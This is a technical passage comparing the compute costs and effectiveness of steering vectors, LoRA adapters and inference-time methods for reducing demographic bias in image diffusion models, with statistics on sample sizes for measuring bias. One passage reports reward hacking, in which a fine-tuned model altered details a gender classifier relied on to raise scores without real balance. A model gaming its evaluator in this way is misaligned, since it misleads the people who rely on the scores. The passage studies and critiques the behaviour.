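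Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, about one four-millionth of the model's existing computation. The vector fits in 8 kilobytes. Computing it can take less than a second at the speed assumed for training, since running the model on 200 contrasting prompts of 100 tokens each requires 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Methods that also select where in the model to intervene take longer. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes of preparation.

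These tiny numbers measure the added arithmetic, which may not reflect the added delay. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), steering a robot-control model added 31 milliseconds to a calculation that normally took 127. Simpler vectors added almost the same delay, because it came from the software that interrupts the model to make the change. Better-integrated software should avoid most of this delay.

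A method can also save time in one step but add it in another that is easier to overlook. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) replaced a long passage of instructions with a steering vector, which cut the time needed to read the prompt from 280 to 71 milliseconds and added no measurable delay per token afterwards. But it computed a new vector and strength for each task, which took another 208 milliseconds, so overall it was no faster. Someone who used the same vector for every request would need to do that step only once.

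An adapter merged into the model's weights adds no computation per token, but it needs its own 16 GB copy of the model. Many unmerged adapters can share one copy. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters and found a median rank of 16. An unmerged adapter of that rank adds about 0.5% to the FLOPs for each token, and one of rank 64 adds about 2%.

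The measured delay can be much longer. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, found that one rank-64 adapter slowed a model of similar size by 16% when the model answered a single request using standard software. Each adapter calculation is tiny, but the GPU has to start it separately and wait for it to finish. The slowdown grew to 26% when the model's weights were stored in 8 bits and 43% in 4 bits, because compression sped up the rest of the work but not the adapter. Merging is a poor solution for such compressed models, since rounding can erase a small adapter's effect. Tran and Yu instead rearranged the calculations so that most of the adapter's work overlaps with the model's.

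An operator who runs several adapters loses some of the benefit of caching too. The values stored for a prompt depend on which adapter was active, and Kliukovkin notes that another adapter generally can't reuse them. Switching between adapters can also be slow. In the commercial image service described in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), most of the extra time came from loading and merging the first adapter in a request.

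Sampling several answers and keeping the best one usually takes the most compute. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard estimate for generating text, 2 × weights × generated tokens, which is multiplied by N for N answers. The model has to read the question only once, so with eight answers the example request takes 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, more than six times the original amount. This doesn't include choosing the best answer. Using a judge model of the same size would more than double the total, since reading a token takes as many FLOPs as writing one.

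| Control | Extra FLOPs per request | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200-token prompt, not cached | 3.3 × 10¹² | 51% |
| 200-token prompt, cached | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.7% |
| Steering vector at one layer | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 0.00003% |
| Merged adapter | 0 | 0% |
| Unmerged adapter, rank 16 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.5% |
| Unmerged adapter, rank 64 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 2% |
| Best of eight answers, before judging | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 525% |

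### The cost of measurement

Every method in the table needs testing, and for output bias this means generating many outputs and counting. If the true share of women among a model's CEOs is p, the share in a random batch of n pictures will typically miss it by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of batches will land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. To find out how many outputs will bring the estimate within a margin e, rearrange the formula:

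n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

For an even split and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 384 outputs. With only 20 outputs, the standard error is 11 points, so a balanced model could easily produce 6 or 14 women. The test by Raza and colleagues with ten images per condition has a standard error of up to 16 points.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many outputs, and getting within 1 point takes about 9,600. Comparing a model before and after a change also takes more outputs, because both measurements contain errors. Estimating the difference to within 5 points takes about 768 outputs from each version.

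For rare behaviours, the question is usually how many outputs without the behaviour are needed to rule out a given rate. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of outputs, there's about a 5% chance that 300 in a row won't show it. So 300 outputs without it support the claim that the rate is below 1% for the kind of prompt tested, but not that it's zero.

These numbers are each for one type of prompt. Checking 20 occupations with a margin of 5 points for each takes 7,680 pictures. If Gupta and Brown divided their 8,000 pictures evenly, they had 100 per occupation and model, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points. That's enough to detect a large skew in one occupation but not a modest change between generations.

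Generating test images can take more computation than training on them. Diffusion models normally train on one randomly chosen noise level per picture, so a training step takes about as much computation per picture as three forward passes through the denoiser. Generating a picture in 30 steps takes 30 passes, or 60 with the usual form of guidance, which runs the denoiser both with and without the prompt. Generating 384 test pictures with guidance therefore takes about as much denoiser computation as training once on each of 7,680 pictures.

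Someone then has to label the pictures. At ten seconds each, a person would need just over an hour for 384 pictures and about 21 hours for 7,680. Software is faster, but it makes mistakes that a larger sample can't remove. If a classifier labels 10% of women as men and 5% of men as women, it will report 47.5% women for a balanced model, however many pictures it labels. A tester can correct for this by having people label some of the pictures to measure the classifier's error rates.

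Searching for good settings can cancel much of the computing advantage of a retraining-free method. Suppose a researcher tests a steering vector at each of 32 layers and five strengths, generating 384 answers for each of the 160 combinations. At 6.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per answer, the search takes 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which is more than the LoRA run in the example and nearly as much as full fine-tuning. It would be more sensible to test 20 answers per combination first, which takes about a twentieth of the compute, and use large samples only for the few settings that look promising.

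## Training the change into the model

Training a change into a model requires choosing what to train on, which weights to train, how large to make each adjustment, and which saved copy of the model to keep. Demographic balance in image models is a useful test case because several research teams have trained for it in quite different ways and published their results.

### Examples or a reward

Training on examples works well when people can judge each output by itself, such as an accountant's answer to a tax question. But balance in pictures of CEOs is a property of the whole batch, so it can't be judged from a single picture. A developer can still fine-tune on a balanced collection and hope that the model learns the proportion.

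*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. Its fairness score runs from 0 to 1. A model that draws only men scores about 0, and one that draws every gender, age group and race equally often scores 1, even when the prompt contains a loaded word such as "professional" or "aggressive". Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started at 0.52. Fine-tuning on a large collection of face photos raised it to 0.62, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.68. Fine-tuning also lowered an automatic aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.34, perhaps because the model learned the look of the photos along with their demographics. Reinforcement learning lowered the aesthetic score only to 5.76.

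The reward in this experiment depends on the rest of the batch. If N pictures come from one prompt and N_k of them show group k, each picture of that group earns

reward = log((N − N_k) ÷ N_k)

Suppose 8 out of 10 pictures show men. Each picture of a man gets a reward of log(2/8), or −1.4, and each picture of a woman gets +1.4, so training makes the model more likely to generate women. At five of each, every reward is zero and training no longer favours either gender. Age and race have more than two groups, so the researchers subtract the average reward to make an even split give zero there too. They also penalise the model for drifting away from the original, which helps protect image quality.

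With this method, the developer has to trust whatever software scores the pictures.

### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

Whether a small adapter is enough depends mainly on how much the model has to learn. Thinking Machines Lab trained language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 1 to 512, using one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset. It measured log loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token. High-rank adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly than full fine-tuning, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

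The lab gives two rough figures that help in choosing a rank. A network can store about 2 bits of information per trained weight, and memorising a typical text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. The 10 million tokens in the last section's example therefore contain up to about 10 million bits, while the rank-16 adapter, with 42 million weights, could store about 84 million. Even rank 2 might just be enough. These figures are only a guide, because learning a general pattern takes less capacity than memorising every example, and the 2-bit figure describes what a network can store after very long training.

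LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset is very large. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using up to about 20 billion tokens of text. LoRA learned less of the new material but kept more of what the model could already do. This is consistent with the adapter's limited capacity. An adapter of rank 256 on every layer of the 8-billion-weight model has about 700 million weights, enough to store 1.4 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens could contain 20 billion bits. Full fine-tuning is the better choice for teaching a model a whole new field from a large body of text.

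Reinforcement learning gives the model very little information. Common algorithms give one score for a whole answer, which provides roughly 1 bit. The experiment with 10,000 maths problems and 32 answers to each therefore supplied about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. The tests used maths problems with right or wrong answers, and an algorithm that extracted more information from each answer might need a larger adapter.

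The position of the adapter also matters. The original LoRA paper recommended attaching it only to the attention parts of each layer, and many people followed this advice. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results by attaching it to the feed-forward parts, which contain most of the weights. A rank-256 adapter on attention alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter of almost the same size on the feed-forward parts alone. Adapting the attention parts as well as the feed-forward parts made little difference.

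In some experiments, a large batch size (the number of examples that contribute to each update) also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods performed best with small batches, though.

Two models with the same loss can have quite different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared weights using singular value decomposition, which splits a grid of weights into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. After LoRA training, the grids contained strong new patterns unlike those in the original model, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. They found none after full fine-tuning. When they reduced the strength of these dimensions, the model recovered much of its skill at predicting the kind of text it was originally trained on and lost very little of its performance on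 the new task.

The paper doesn't refute Thinking Machines Lab, even though its subtitle calls the equivalence of the two methods an illusion. Thinking Machines Lab measured how well models learned new data, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues studied how the weights changed and what the models forgot. They agree that models trained with LoRA generally forget less than those trained with full fine-tuning. Their strongest warning is that intruder dimensions accumulate when someone fine-tunes a model with LoRA on one task after another, a setting in which LoRA models tended to do worse. A developer who expects to make a long series of changes could return to the original weights each time and train one adapter on all the data so far.

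### The learning rate and the checkpoint

Across models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab estimated the ratio at 9.8 by fitting it to results from 14 Llama and Qwen models. Someone who knows that 0.00001 works for full fine-tuning of a model can therefore start with 0.0001 for LoRA and try a few values on either side.

In preliminary results, the best ratio is closer to 15 for runs of fewer than about 100 updates. The grid B starts as all zeros, so at first changes to A have no effect on the product BA. Each update has a stronger effect on the adapter as B grows, and a short run ends before this effect reaches its full strength.

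The best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, because the standard software divides the adapter's output by its rank. Nobody has fully explained the tenfold ratio. The lab's attempted explanation implied that the ratio would depend on the model's width, but in the experiments it didn't.

Longer training isn't always better, so developers save checkpoints during training and test them. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Xudong Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 10,000 updates to reduce gender bias, saved a checkpoint every 200 updates, and reported the best of the 50. The best of 50 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck, so a developer should retest the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Shen and colleagues kept 10 occupations for validation, separate from the 1,000 they trained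 on and the 50 in their final test.

### Matching a target distribution

Shen and colleagues used neither example pictures nor reinforcement learning. A gender classifier is itself a neural network, so gradient descent can work backwards from the classifier's verdict, through the picture, to the weights that produced it. Each update has several steps:

1. The model generates 24 pictures from one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a CEO, a person".
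2. Software finds the largest face in each picture, and the classifier estimates the probability that it is male or female.
3. An algorithm looks for the smallest set of changes that would make the batch match the target.
4. Each picture that gets a clear target contributes to the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a batch has 20 men and 4 women, and the target is an even split. About eight of the men would have to become women, and those whose faces the classifier found least clearly male would need the smallest changes. Because a balanced model would often draw 10 or 14 women instead of exactly 12, the method calculates how often each picture would have to be a woman across all the batches such a model might produce. If neither gender reaches 80% for a picture, the method leaves that picture out of this part of the loss.

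For the others, the loss is

L_align = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability of the target gender)

If a picture's target is female, it adds 2.3 to the sum when the classifier gives it a 10% chance of being female and 0.1 when the chance is 90%. Two more terms discourage unwanted changes. One compares each picture with the one the original model generates from the same random noise, and the other compares each face with photos of real people. The first term is weaker for pictures whose gender has to change, especially on the face.

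The gradient has to pass through about 20 denoising steps. Each step affects all the later ones, so the exact gradient contained long products of terms that grew out of control. In one test, 1,000 updates didn't reduce the loss at all. Shen and colleagues got training to work by ignoring how each step's effect passes through later steps.

Shen and colleagues' run took around 48 hours on eight A100 data-centre GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same image model on ten classes of picture in 1 GPU-hour on a different GPU. Shen and colleagues' method needs far more GPU time because every update generates complete pictures and then works backwards through the whole generation process. Their run also covered 1,000 occupations.

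The researchers trained a rank-50 adapter on the text encoder and measured the gap between the shares of men and women in the generated pictures. On 50 occupations outside the training set, the average gap fell from 0.67 to 0.23, roughly from an 83:17 split to 62:38. Some of the remaining gap is noise, because even a perfectly balanced model would show an average gap of about 0.10 with 60 pictures per occupation. The pictures matched their prompts as well as before, according to an automatic score.

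The target split can also be uneven. In another run, the team aimed for 25% older people while balancing gender and race, and got 24.8% on average. That run took 56 hours, or 448 GPU-hours.

Training very few numbers was enough to narrow the gap. With all the weights frozen, training five artificial tokens to put in front of every prompt reduced it to 0.24. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, five tokens amount to 3,840 numbers. Most of the computation went into the gradient, so a smaller adapter wouldn't have reduced the total much.

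### Balancing a model with less computing

*LightFair* avoids that gradient by leaving the denoiser out of the training loss. CLIP embeds text and pictures in a shared space, where "CEO" is closer to the average picture of a male CEO than to that of a female one. Across 80 occupations, a larger difference between the two distances correlated with a stronger gender bias in the generated pictures. The method trains a rank-50 adapter on the text encoder to make the distances equal. Other loss terms keep picture quality similar for both genders and stop the embedding from drifting too far.

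To protect image quality, LightFair uses the original text encoder for the first quarter of denoising, when the general layout forms. It then switches to the trained encoder for the rest, when details such as hair and facial features appear. The switch is an inference-time change, so someone who loads the adapter into ordinary software gets the trained encoder but not the switch.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average gender gap fell from 0.73 to 0.30, or from a split of about 86:14 to 65:35. The aesthetic score barely changed, from 4.78 to 4.79. In the same study, Shen and colleagues' method produced a gap of 0.38 and an aesthetic score of 4.38. The difference in gap between the two methods is within the reported margins, but Shen and colleagues' method scored clearly lower on aesthetics.

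That comparison may be unfair to the older method, because *LightFair* may have tested a version that also trains the denoiser. The paper lists the method as having 18.3 million trained parameters, more than twice as many as a rank-50 adapter would have on every weight matrix in the text encoder's layers. Shen and colleagues advise against training the denoiser because it can harm image quality.

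The figures in LightFair's appendix don't show a simple reduction to the "1/4 of the training burden" claimed in its abstract. One training iteration took 2.4 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Shen and colleagues' method and 3.0 for the fastest of the other methods. The 14.4 seconds is exactly 48 hours divided by the 12,000 iterations of Shen and colleagues' experiment on race, which ran on eight A100s. LightFair ran on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. If the 14.4 seconds was calculated that way, LightFair used far less than a sixth of the GPU time per iteration.

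The total computing time is harder to work out. LightFair's algorithm generates 50 pictures of each gender in each of 160 training rounds. At the paper's own speed of 0.063 seconds per denoising step, a single 30-step picture takes almost two seconds, so the 2.4 seconds can't include generating 100 of them. Generating new pictures every round would take up to about eight hours per occupation, while generating one set and reusing it would take about three minutes. Even at eight hours each, the six occupations in the main experiments would need about 50 GPU-hours, well below 384, but six occupations is a much smaller job than 1,000.

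Chen and colleagues also used consumer hardware. They attached rank-32 adapters to the attention parts of the denoiser and trained them by reinforcement learning on six RTX 4090s. Using only six cards puts this kind of training within reach of a small lab, though the total computation also depends on how long they ran. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the fairness score rose from 0.66 to 0.79, with almost no change in the aesthetic score.

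| Method | Model | Hardware | Fairness, before and after | Image quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 A100s for 48 hours | Gender gap 0.67 → 0.23 | Match to prompt 0.39 → 0.39 |
| LightFair | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1 RTX 4090 | Gender gap 0.73 → 0.30 | Aesthetic score 4.78 → 4.79 |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 RTX 4090s | Evenness score 0.66 → 0.79 | Aesthetic score 5.79 → 5.76 |
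| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6 RTX 4090s | Evenness score 0.52 → 0.68 | Aesthetic score 5.79 → 5.76 |

Lower gaps and higher evenness scores are better. The teams used different prompts, classifiers and quality measures, so the table can't show which method is best.

### How training goes wrong

All three methods can fail while their scores improve. The clearest example comes from Shen and colleagues, who tried training the denoiser instead of the text encoder. This gave slightly better scores, with a gender gap of 0.22 instead of 0.23 and a similarity to the original model's pictures of 0.90 instead of 0.77. But some faces had damaged skin texture, and others looked to the lead author like one gender while the classifier confidently labelled them as the other. The model had learned to change small details that the classifier relied on. The denoiser version also scored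 well on separate classifiers that the team had trained for the evaluation, so the problem was found only when a person looked at the pictures.

In reinforcement learning, raising the reward without achieving its purpose is called reward hacking. Chen and colleagues argue that they avoided it, because their fairness score rose along with the reward during training. This is weak evidence, because the same classifiers appear to have produced both numbers. The classifiers got gender, age and race all correct for 90% of 518 test pictures, but those pictures came from ordinary models, and training against a classifier can produce the kinds of picture it gets wrong. Any human check of the classifiers' errors therefore has to use pictures from the trained model, and the people labelling them shouldn't see the classifiers' answers.

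Loss of image quality is easier to see if the old and new models generate images from the same prompts and the same random noise. Shen and colleagues did this with 19 prompts written by users. One author looked through this small set of images and thought most of the pairs looked alike, but one face had an unnatural texture, some cartoons became noisier, and the new model seemed worse at generating Snoop Dogg. When the team trained on occupations, sports and other kinds of prompt together, the model also seemed more likely to generate faces that mixed male and female features.

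The average gender gap can fall even when a model overcorrects, because it ignores which gender is overrepresented. If the nurses a model generates go from 90% women to 35% women, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which looks like a success. Listing the share of women for each occupation would reveal the reversal. Correcting bias in one trait can also increase it in another. When Shen and colleagues trained only for racial balance, the gender gap grew from 0.67 to 0.74. Training for both at once reduced it to 0.16.

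A correction may also work only for prompts like those in the training set. With more varied prompts about the same six occupations, such as "A taxi driver from Crimea", *LightFair* reduced the gender gap only from 0.61 to 0.48. Testing with the training template alone would miss most of the remaining bias.

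## Controlling image generation while the model runs

People can also correct an image model's bias without training it, by changing the numbers that pass through the model while it makes each picture. The simplest methods change only the text embedding. Others change the denoising process, and some of these make each picture take more than ten times as long to generate.

### Shifting the text embedding

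To build the averages behind their steering vectors, Vice and colleagues collect captions that contain a label, such as "dog", from public sets of captioned photos. Averaging the captions' embeddings should cancel out most of what differs between them, such as a beach in one and a sofa in another, and keep what they share. With averages c_A and c_B for two labels, a prompt's embedding X becomes

X′ = X + S·(c_B − c_A)

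A strength S of 0 leaves the prompt unchanged, and 1 moves it by the full distance between the two averages. The user can also set S above 1, or below 0 to move the prompt away from B.

The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by shifting prompts about dogs towards cats. They used the same random starting noise at each strength of the shift and had a CLIP classifier label the pictures.

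| Strength | Labelled as cats | Average confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 96% |
| 0 | 4% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 85% |
| 1 | 44% | 52% |
| 1.25 | 69% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 19% |
| 2 | 92% | 9% |
| 3 | 93% | 6% |

Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 increases the share of pictures that show cats by 6 percentage points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 34. For half the pictures to show cats, the strength must be slightly above 1.

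The right strength also depends on the pair of labels. At a strength of 1, the classifier labelled 56% of the shifted bird pictures as planes but only 18% of the shifted horse pictures as deer.

The classifier had to choose one of the two labels, even for a strange picture. When the researchers used a captioning model instead, they measured a lower success rate. At a strength of 3, the classifier labelled 99% of the shifted horse pictures as deer, but only 67% of their captions mentioned a deer.

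### Balancing pictures of people

To balance pictures of people, Vice and colleagues took captions containing "person" and made copies that replaced it with "man" or "woman". For age and race, they put "young", "old", "white", "black" or "asian" before "person". Because the captions for different labels were almost identical, the differences between their averages should reflect little besides the label.

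They then looked for strengths that would balance gender, age and race, in that order, for a prompt such as "a picture of a person". They ran this search once with 20 random seeds (numbers that fix the starting noise) and once with 100, again using CLIP to label the pictures.

| Seeds | Stage | Men | Young | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Unaltered | 50% | 90% | 23% | 38% | 39% |
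| 100 | After age step | 53% | 53% | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| 100 | After race step | 45% | 47% | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 20 | Unaltered | 25% | 85% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | After gender step | 50% | 85% | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | After age step | 45% | 55% | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | After race step | 55% | 60% | 30% | 35% | 35% |

With 100 seeds, the age correction, a shift of 0.3 from "young" towards "old", reduced the share of young people from 90% to 53%, a change far too large to be due to chance.

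The gender result is much weaker. The unaltered model was balanced on 100 seeds but generated only 25% men on 20 seeds. A balanced model would generate five or fewer men in 20 pictures about 2% of the time, so either the sample was unlucky or the model's true share of men is somewhat below half. Either way, the 20-seed search probably corrected a skew that came largely from the small sample. Its settings doubled the share of men on those seeds and could easily produce too many men on others.

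With 100 seeds, the race step did little more than undo the age step's effect on race. The age step had reduced the share of white people from 23% to 15%, and the race step raised it to 24%, well short of the target of one third.

The reported shares also appear to come from the same seeds the researchers used to choose the strengths, which makes the method look better than it would on new seeds. They tested only one prompt. The 100-seed settings contain no gender correction because "a person" didn't need one, so there's little reason to expect them to balance a prompt such as "a photo of a CEO".

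The classifier adds more uncertainty. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) later tested CLIP on portraits from another image model and found that it labelled gender perfectly but got race right only 85% of the time. Vice and colleagues used fewer racial labels, which makes the task easier, but even a somewhat lower error rate could hide most of the changes in race in the table.

### What the search costs

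Shifting an embedding takes almost no computation, but finding the right strengths for the shifts takes a lot. Vice and colleagues generated pictures for every combination of strengths within a range. They give a step size of 5% for gender, which presumably means 0.05, and none for race. The table assumes steps of 0.05 throughout, which is a guess for race but fits the race strengths they ended up with, 0.05 and −0.15.

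| Search | Combinations, 20 seeds | Pictures, 20 seeds | Combinations, 100 seeds | Pictures, 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 11² = 121 | 2,420 | 8² = 64 | 6,400 |
| Age | 11² = 121 | 2,420 | 8² = 64 | 6,400 |
| Race | 5³ = 125 | 2,500 | 9³ = 729 | 72,900 |
| Total | 367 | 7,340 | 857 | 85,700 |

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 1.78 seconds per picture on an RTX A5000, a workstation GPU. At that speed, the 20-seed search takes about 3.6 GPU-hours and the 100-seed search about 42. The search for race takes 36 of those 42 hours because it covers three strengths together, which multiplies the number of combinations.

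That is much less than the 384 GPU-hours of the fairness fine-tuning run described earlier, but that run covered 1,000 occupations. If every occupation needed its own 20-seed search, 1,000 searches would take about 3,600 GPU-hours on the slower A5000. The method saves computation if the user has only a few prompts or if the same strengths work for many prompts. Vice and colleagues didn't test whether strengths can be reused in this way.

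### Choosing a target for each picture

Vice and colleagues apply the same shift to every picture. This can produce a mixture of men and women only because some random starting points need a smaller shift than others to change from one to the other. At the strength that gives an even split, many pictures may be close to the boundary between the two labels.

Sambandham and Schön avoid this problem by choosing a target for each picture. To get women in half the pictures, their software randomly assigns "female" to half and "male" to the rest, then pushes each embedding firmly in the chosen direction. To match the 31% of women among American chief executives, the user only has to set the probability of "female" to 31%.

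They calculate each direction by comparing prompts about a profession with and without a word such as "female", then averaging the differences over ten professions. The averaging matters because when they calculated the "male" and "female" directions from "mechanic" alone, 96% of the carpenters in the generated images were still men. The full set contains 14 directions: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations such as "black female".

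The researchers tested the vectors on four new professions with two newer models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They measured diversity by entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log_N(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of group i and N is the number of groups. An even split scores 1, and a model that draws only one group scores 0. Scores in between can make a split seem more balanced than it is. For example, an 82:18 split between two genders scores 0.68. The next table converts the scores into the approximate share of the more common gender.

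| Model and profession | Unaltered | Gender vectors | Combined gender and race vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, firefighter | 89% | 50% | 55% |
| FLUX, mechanic | 99% | 50% | 55% |
| FLUX, flight attendant | 92% | 55% | 55% |
| FLUX, nurse | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| SD 3.5, firefighter | 99% | 55% | 55% |
| SD 3.5, mechanic | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| SD 3.5, flight attendant | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| SD 3.5, nurse | 100% | 75% | 72% |

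The method worked very well for firefighters and mechanics, but much less well for nurses and for flight attendants in Stable Diffusion. One likely reason is that the researchers used a strength of 1.25 for every profession. In a separate test, the image of a carpenter changed to a woman at a strength of about 0.75, but the image of a nurse changed to a man only at about 1.5. Choosing a strength for each profession would probably help, but would require another search.

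The combined vectors also made FLUX's images more racially diverse, raising the race entropy for the four professions from 0.08–0.21 to 0.79–0.93. The images still showed the right profession when checked with three visual question-answering models.

Sambandham and Schön describe the added computation as minimal but don't time it. This is plausible, because the software looks up a vector and adds it once per prompt. The vector applies to the whole picture, so a prompt such as "a team of doctors" may produce a team of only men or only women. The method also can't reliably assign different genders to two people in the same scene.

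### Pushing away from a trait during denoising

DeCoDi, a method from Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, changes the denoiser's noise estimates. Ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt. DeCoDi adds a third estimate based on a description of the unwanted trait, then pushes the picture away from it:

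ε = ε_none + s·(ε_prompt − ε_none − γ)

The three ε terms are noise estimates, s is the guidance scale, and γ is mainly a multiple of the difference between ε_trait and ε_none. The software waits several steps before applying γ so the general layout can form.

The researchers generated 200 pictures per occupation with the original SDXL model and 200 with DeCoDi. Two people labelled each picture without knowing which version had produced it.

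| Occupation | Trait to avoid | Original | With DeCoDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Female | 99.5% | 13% |
| Firefighter | White | 88.5% | 11.25% |
| CEO | Elderly | 55.75% | 0.5% |

These are large changes, but all three corrections went too far. Almost all the nurses were now men, and 87.5% of the CEOs were young. The method pushes every picture in the same direction and doesn't aim for a particular proportion.

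Using DeCoDi for only some of the pictures would be a simple remedy, though the researchers didn't test it. If 99.5% of the nurses pictured are women without DeCoDi and 13% are women with it, applying it to a random 57% of pictures should give an even split.

The corrections also changed other traits. The share of elderly nurses rose from 2% to 33.5%, even though the researchers were trying to change only gender. They suspect that the model's internal representations of the traits overlap. Another likely cause is that their description of the unwanted trait included "young female" as well as words such as "woman" and "feminine", so pushing the model away from it also pushed the model away from youth.

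Kupssinskü and colleagues call the added computation negligible but report no timings. Each step that makes three noise estimates instead of two requires 50% more computation from the denoiser. The total increase is somewhat smaller because the early steps use only two.

### Correcting the picture as it forms

Korada and colleagues balance traits in generated pictures without specifying which ones. For a prompt such as "a photo of a person", their method generates 2,000 pictures and records activations from the middle of the denoiser. It trains a small network to map those activations to CLIP's image embeddings, then sorts the results into clusters. With two clusters, the groups roughly matched men and women.

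When the model later generates a batch, the small network estimates at each step how strongly each picture belongs to each cluster. The method averages these estimates over the batch and calculates

loss = Σ P_j log(P_j ÷ U_j)

where P_j is the batch's average share for cluster j and U_j is the target. It then adjusts the activations to reduce the loss, without changing the image model's weights.

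The reported gender split went from the equivalent of 72:28 to almost exactly even, although the starting figure came from an earlier paper. In a sample grid, the share of men rose from 22% to 44%. The clusters also reduced gender imbalance for some new prompts. On a scale where 0 is an even split, it fell from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors and from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians.

However, when the target is an even split between two clusters, the loss is zero both when half the pictures clearly belong to each cluster and when every picture lies halfway between them. With a batch of one, only a halfway picture gives zero. People using this method should therefore check for ambiguous faces as well as counting the labels.

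Automatic clustering can also even out differences that nobody objects to. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", the method reduced the number of scenes without people from 20 to 16 out of 32. There is no obvious reason why half of the images should include people, so someone still has to decide which imbalances matter.

Text Embedding Steering, the method in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, takes more direct control of each picture:

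1. It makes a quick preview from each random seed and uses CLIP to rank the previews from most male to most female.
2. It assigns "male" to the half that already looks more male, and "female" to the other half.
3. During part of the denoising, it estimates what the finished picture will look like and asks CLIP how well that estimate matches the assigned gender and the original prompt.
4. It uses gradient descent to adjust the text embedding, then continues denoising.

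Text Embedding Steering reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women from 0.73 to 0.09 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 100 pictures per profession, a perfectly balanced model that chose genders at random would still show a gap of about 0.08. LightFair, which trains the text encoder, reached 0.30 in the same comparison. FairFace, a different classifier from the one used for steering, labelled the finished pictures, so Text Embedding Steering wasn't simply fitted to the classifier that evaluated it.

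On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gender gap fell only to 0.26, compared with 0.33 for LightFair, and the margins of error overlap. The advantage over LightFair was clearer for race, with a score of 0.15 compared with 0.40.

### Training-free methods can be slow

Text Embedding Steering increased the time per picture from 3.2 to 37.3 seconds on an RTX 4090, and peak memory from 3.6 to 9.9 GB. Most of the extra time comes from adjusting the embedding during 16 of the 40 denoising steps, which adds roughly two seconds to each of those steps. An ordinary step takes less than a tenth of a second. The previews add less than a second per picture.

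LightFair's training also ran on an RTX 4090 and took about 50 GPU-hours for six occupations, by the highest estimate in the previous section. Text Embedding Steering adds 34 seconds per picture, so it uses the same amount of GPU time after about 5,300 pictures. A service that generates thousands of pictures a day would reach that number within days.

*Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly wide range of delays for a different task: making image models obey prompts such as "a bakery with no bread", which often produce bread anyway. Its method, DeRO, recalculates the text embedding once before denoising. The paper compares DeRO with several other methods, including SupEOT and DATE, which run an optimisation for each picture.

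| Method and model | Seconds per picture, before and after | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| DeRO, Stable Diffusion 3 | 4.95 → 4.97 | 1.004 |
| Korada and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.78 → 3.34 | 1.88 |
| SupEOT, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.12 → 14.10 | 6.64 |
| Text Embedding Steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3.19 → 37.29 | 11.69 |
| DATE, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.12 → 27.76 | 13.07 |

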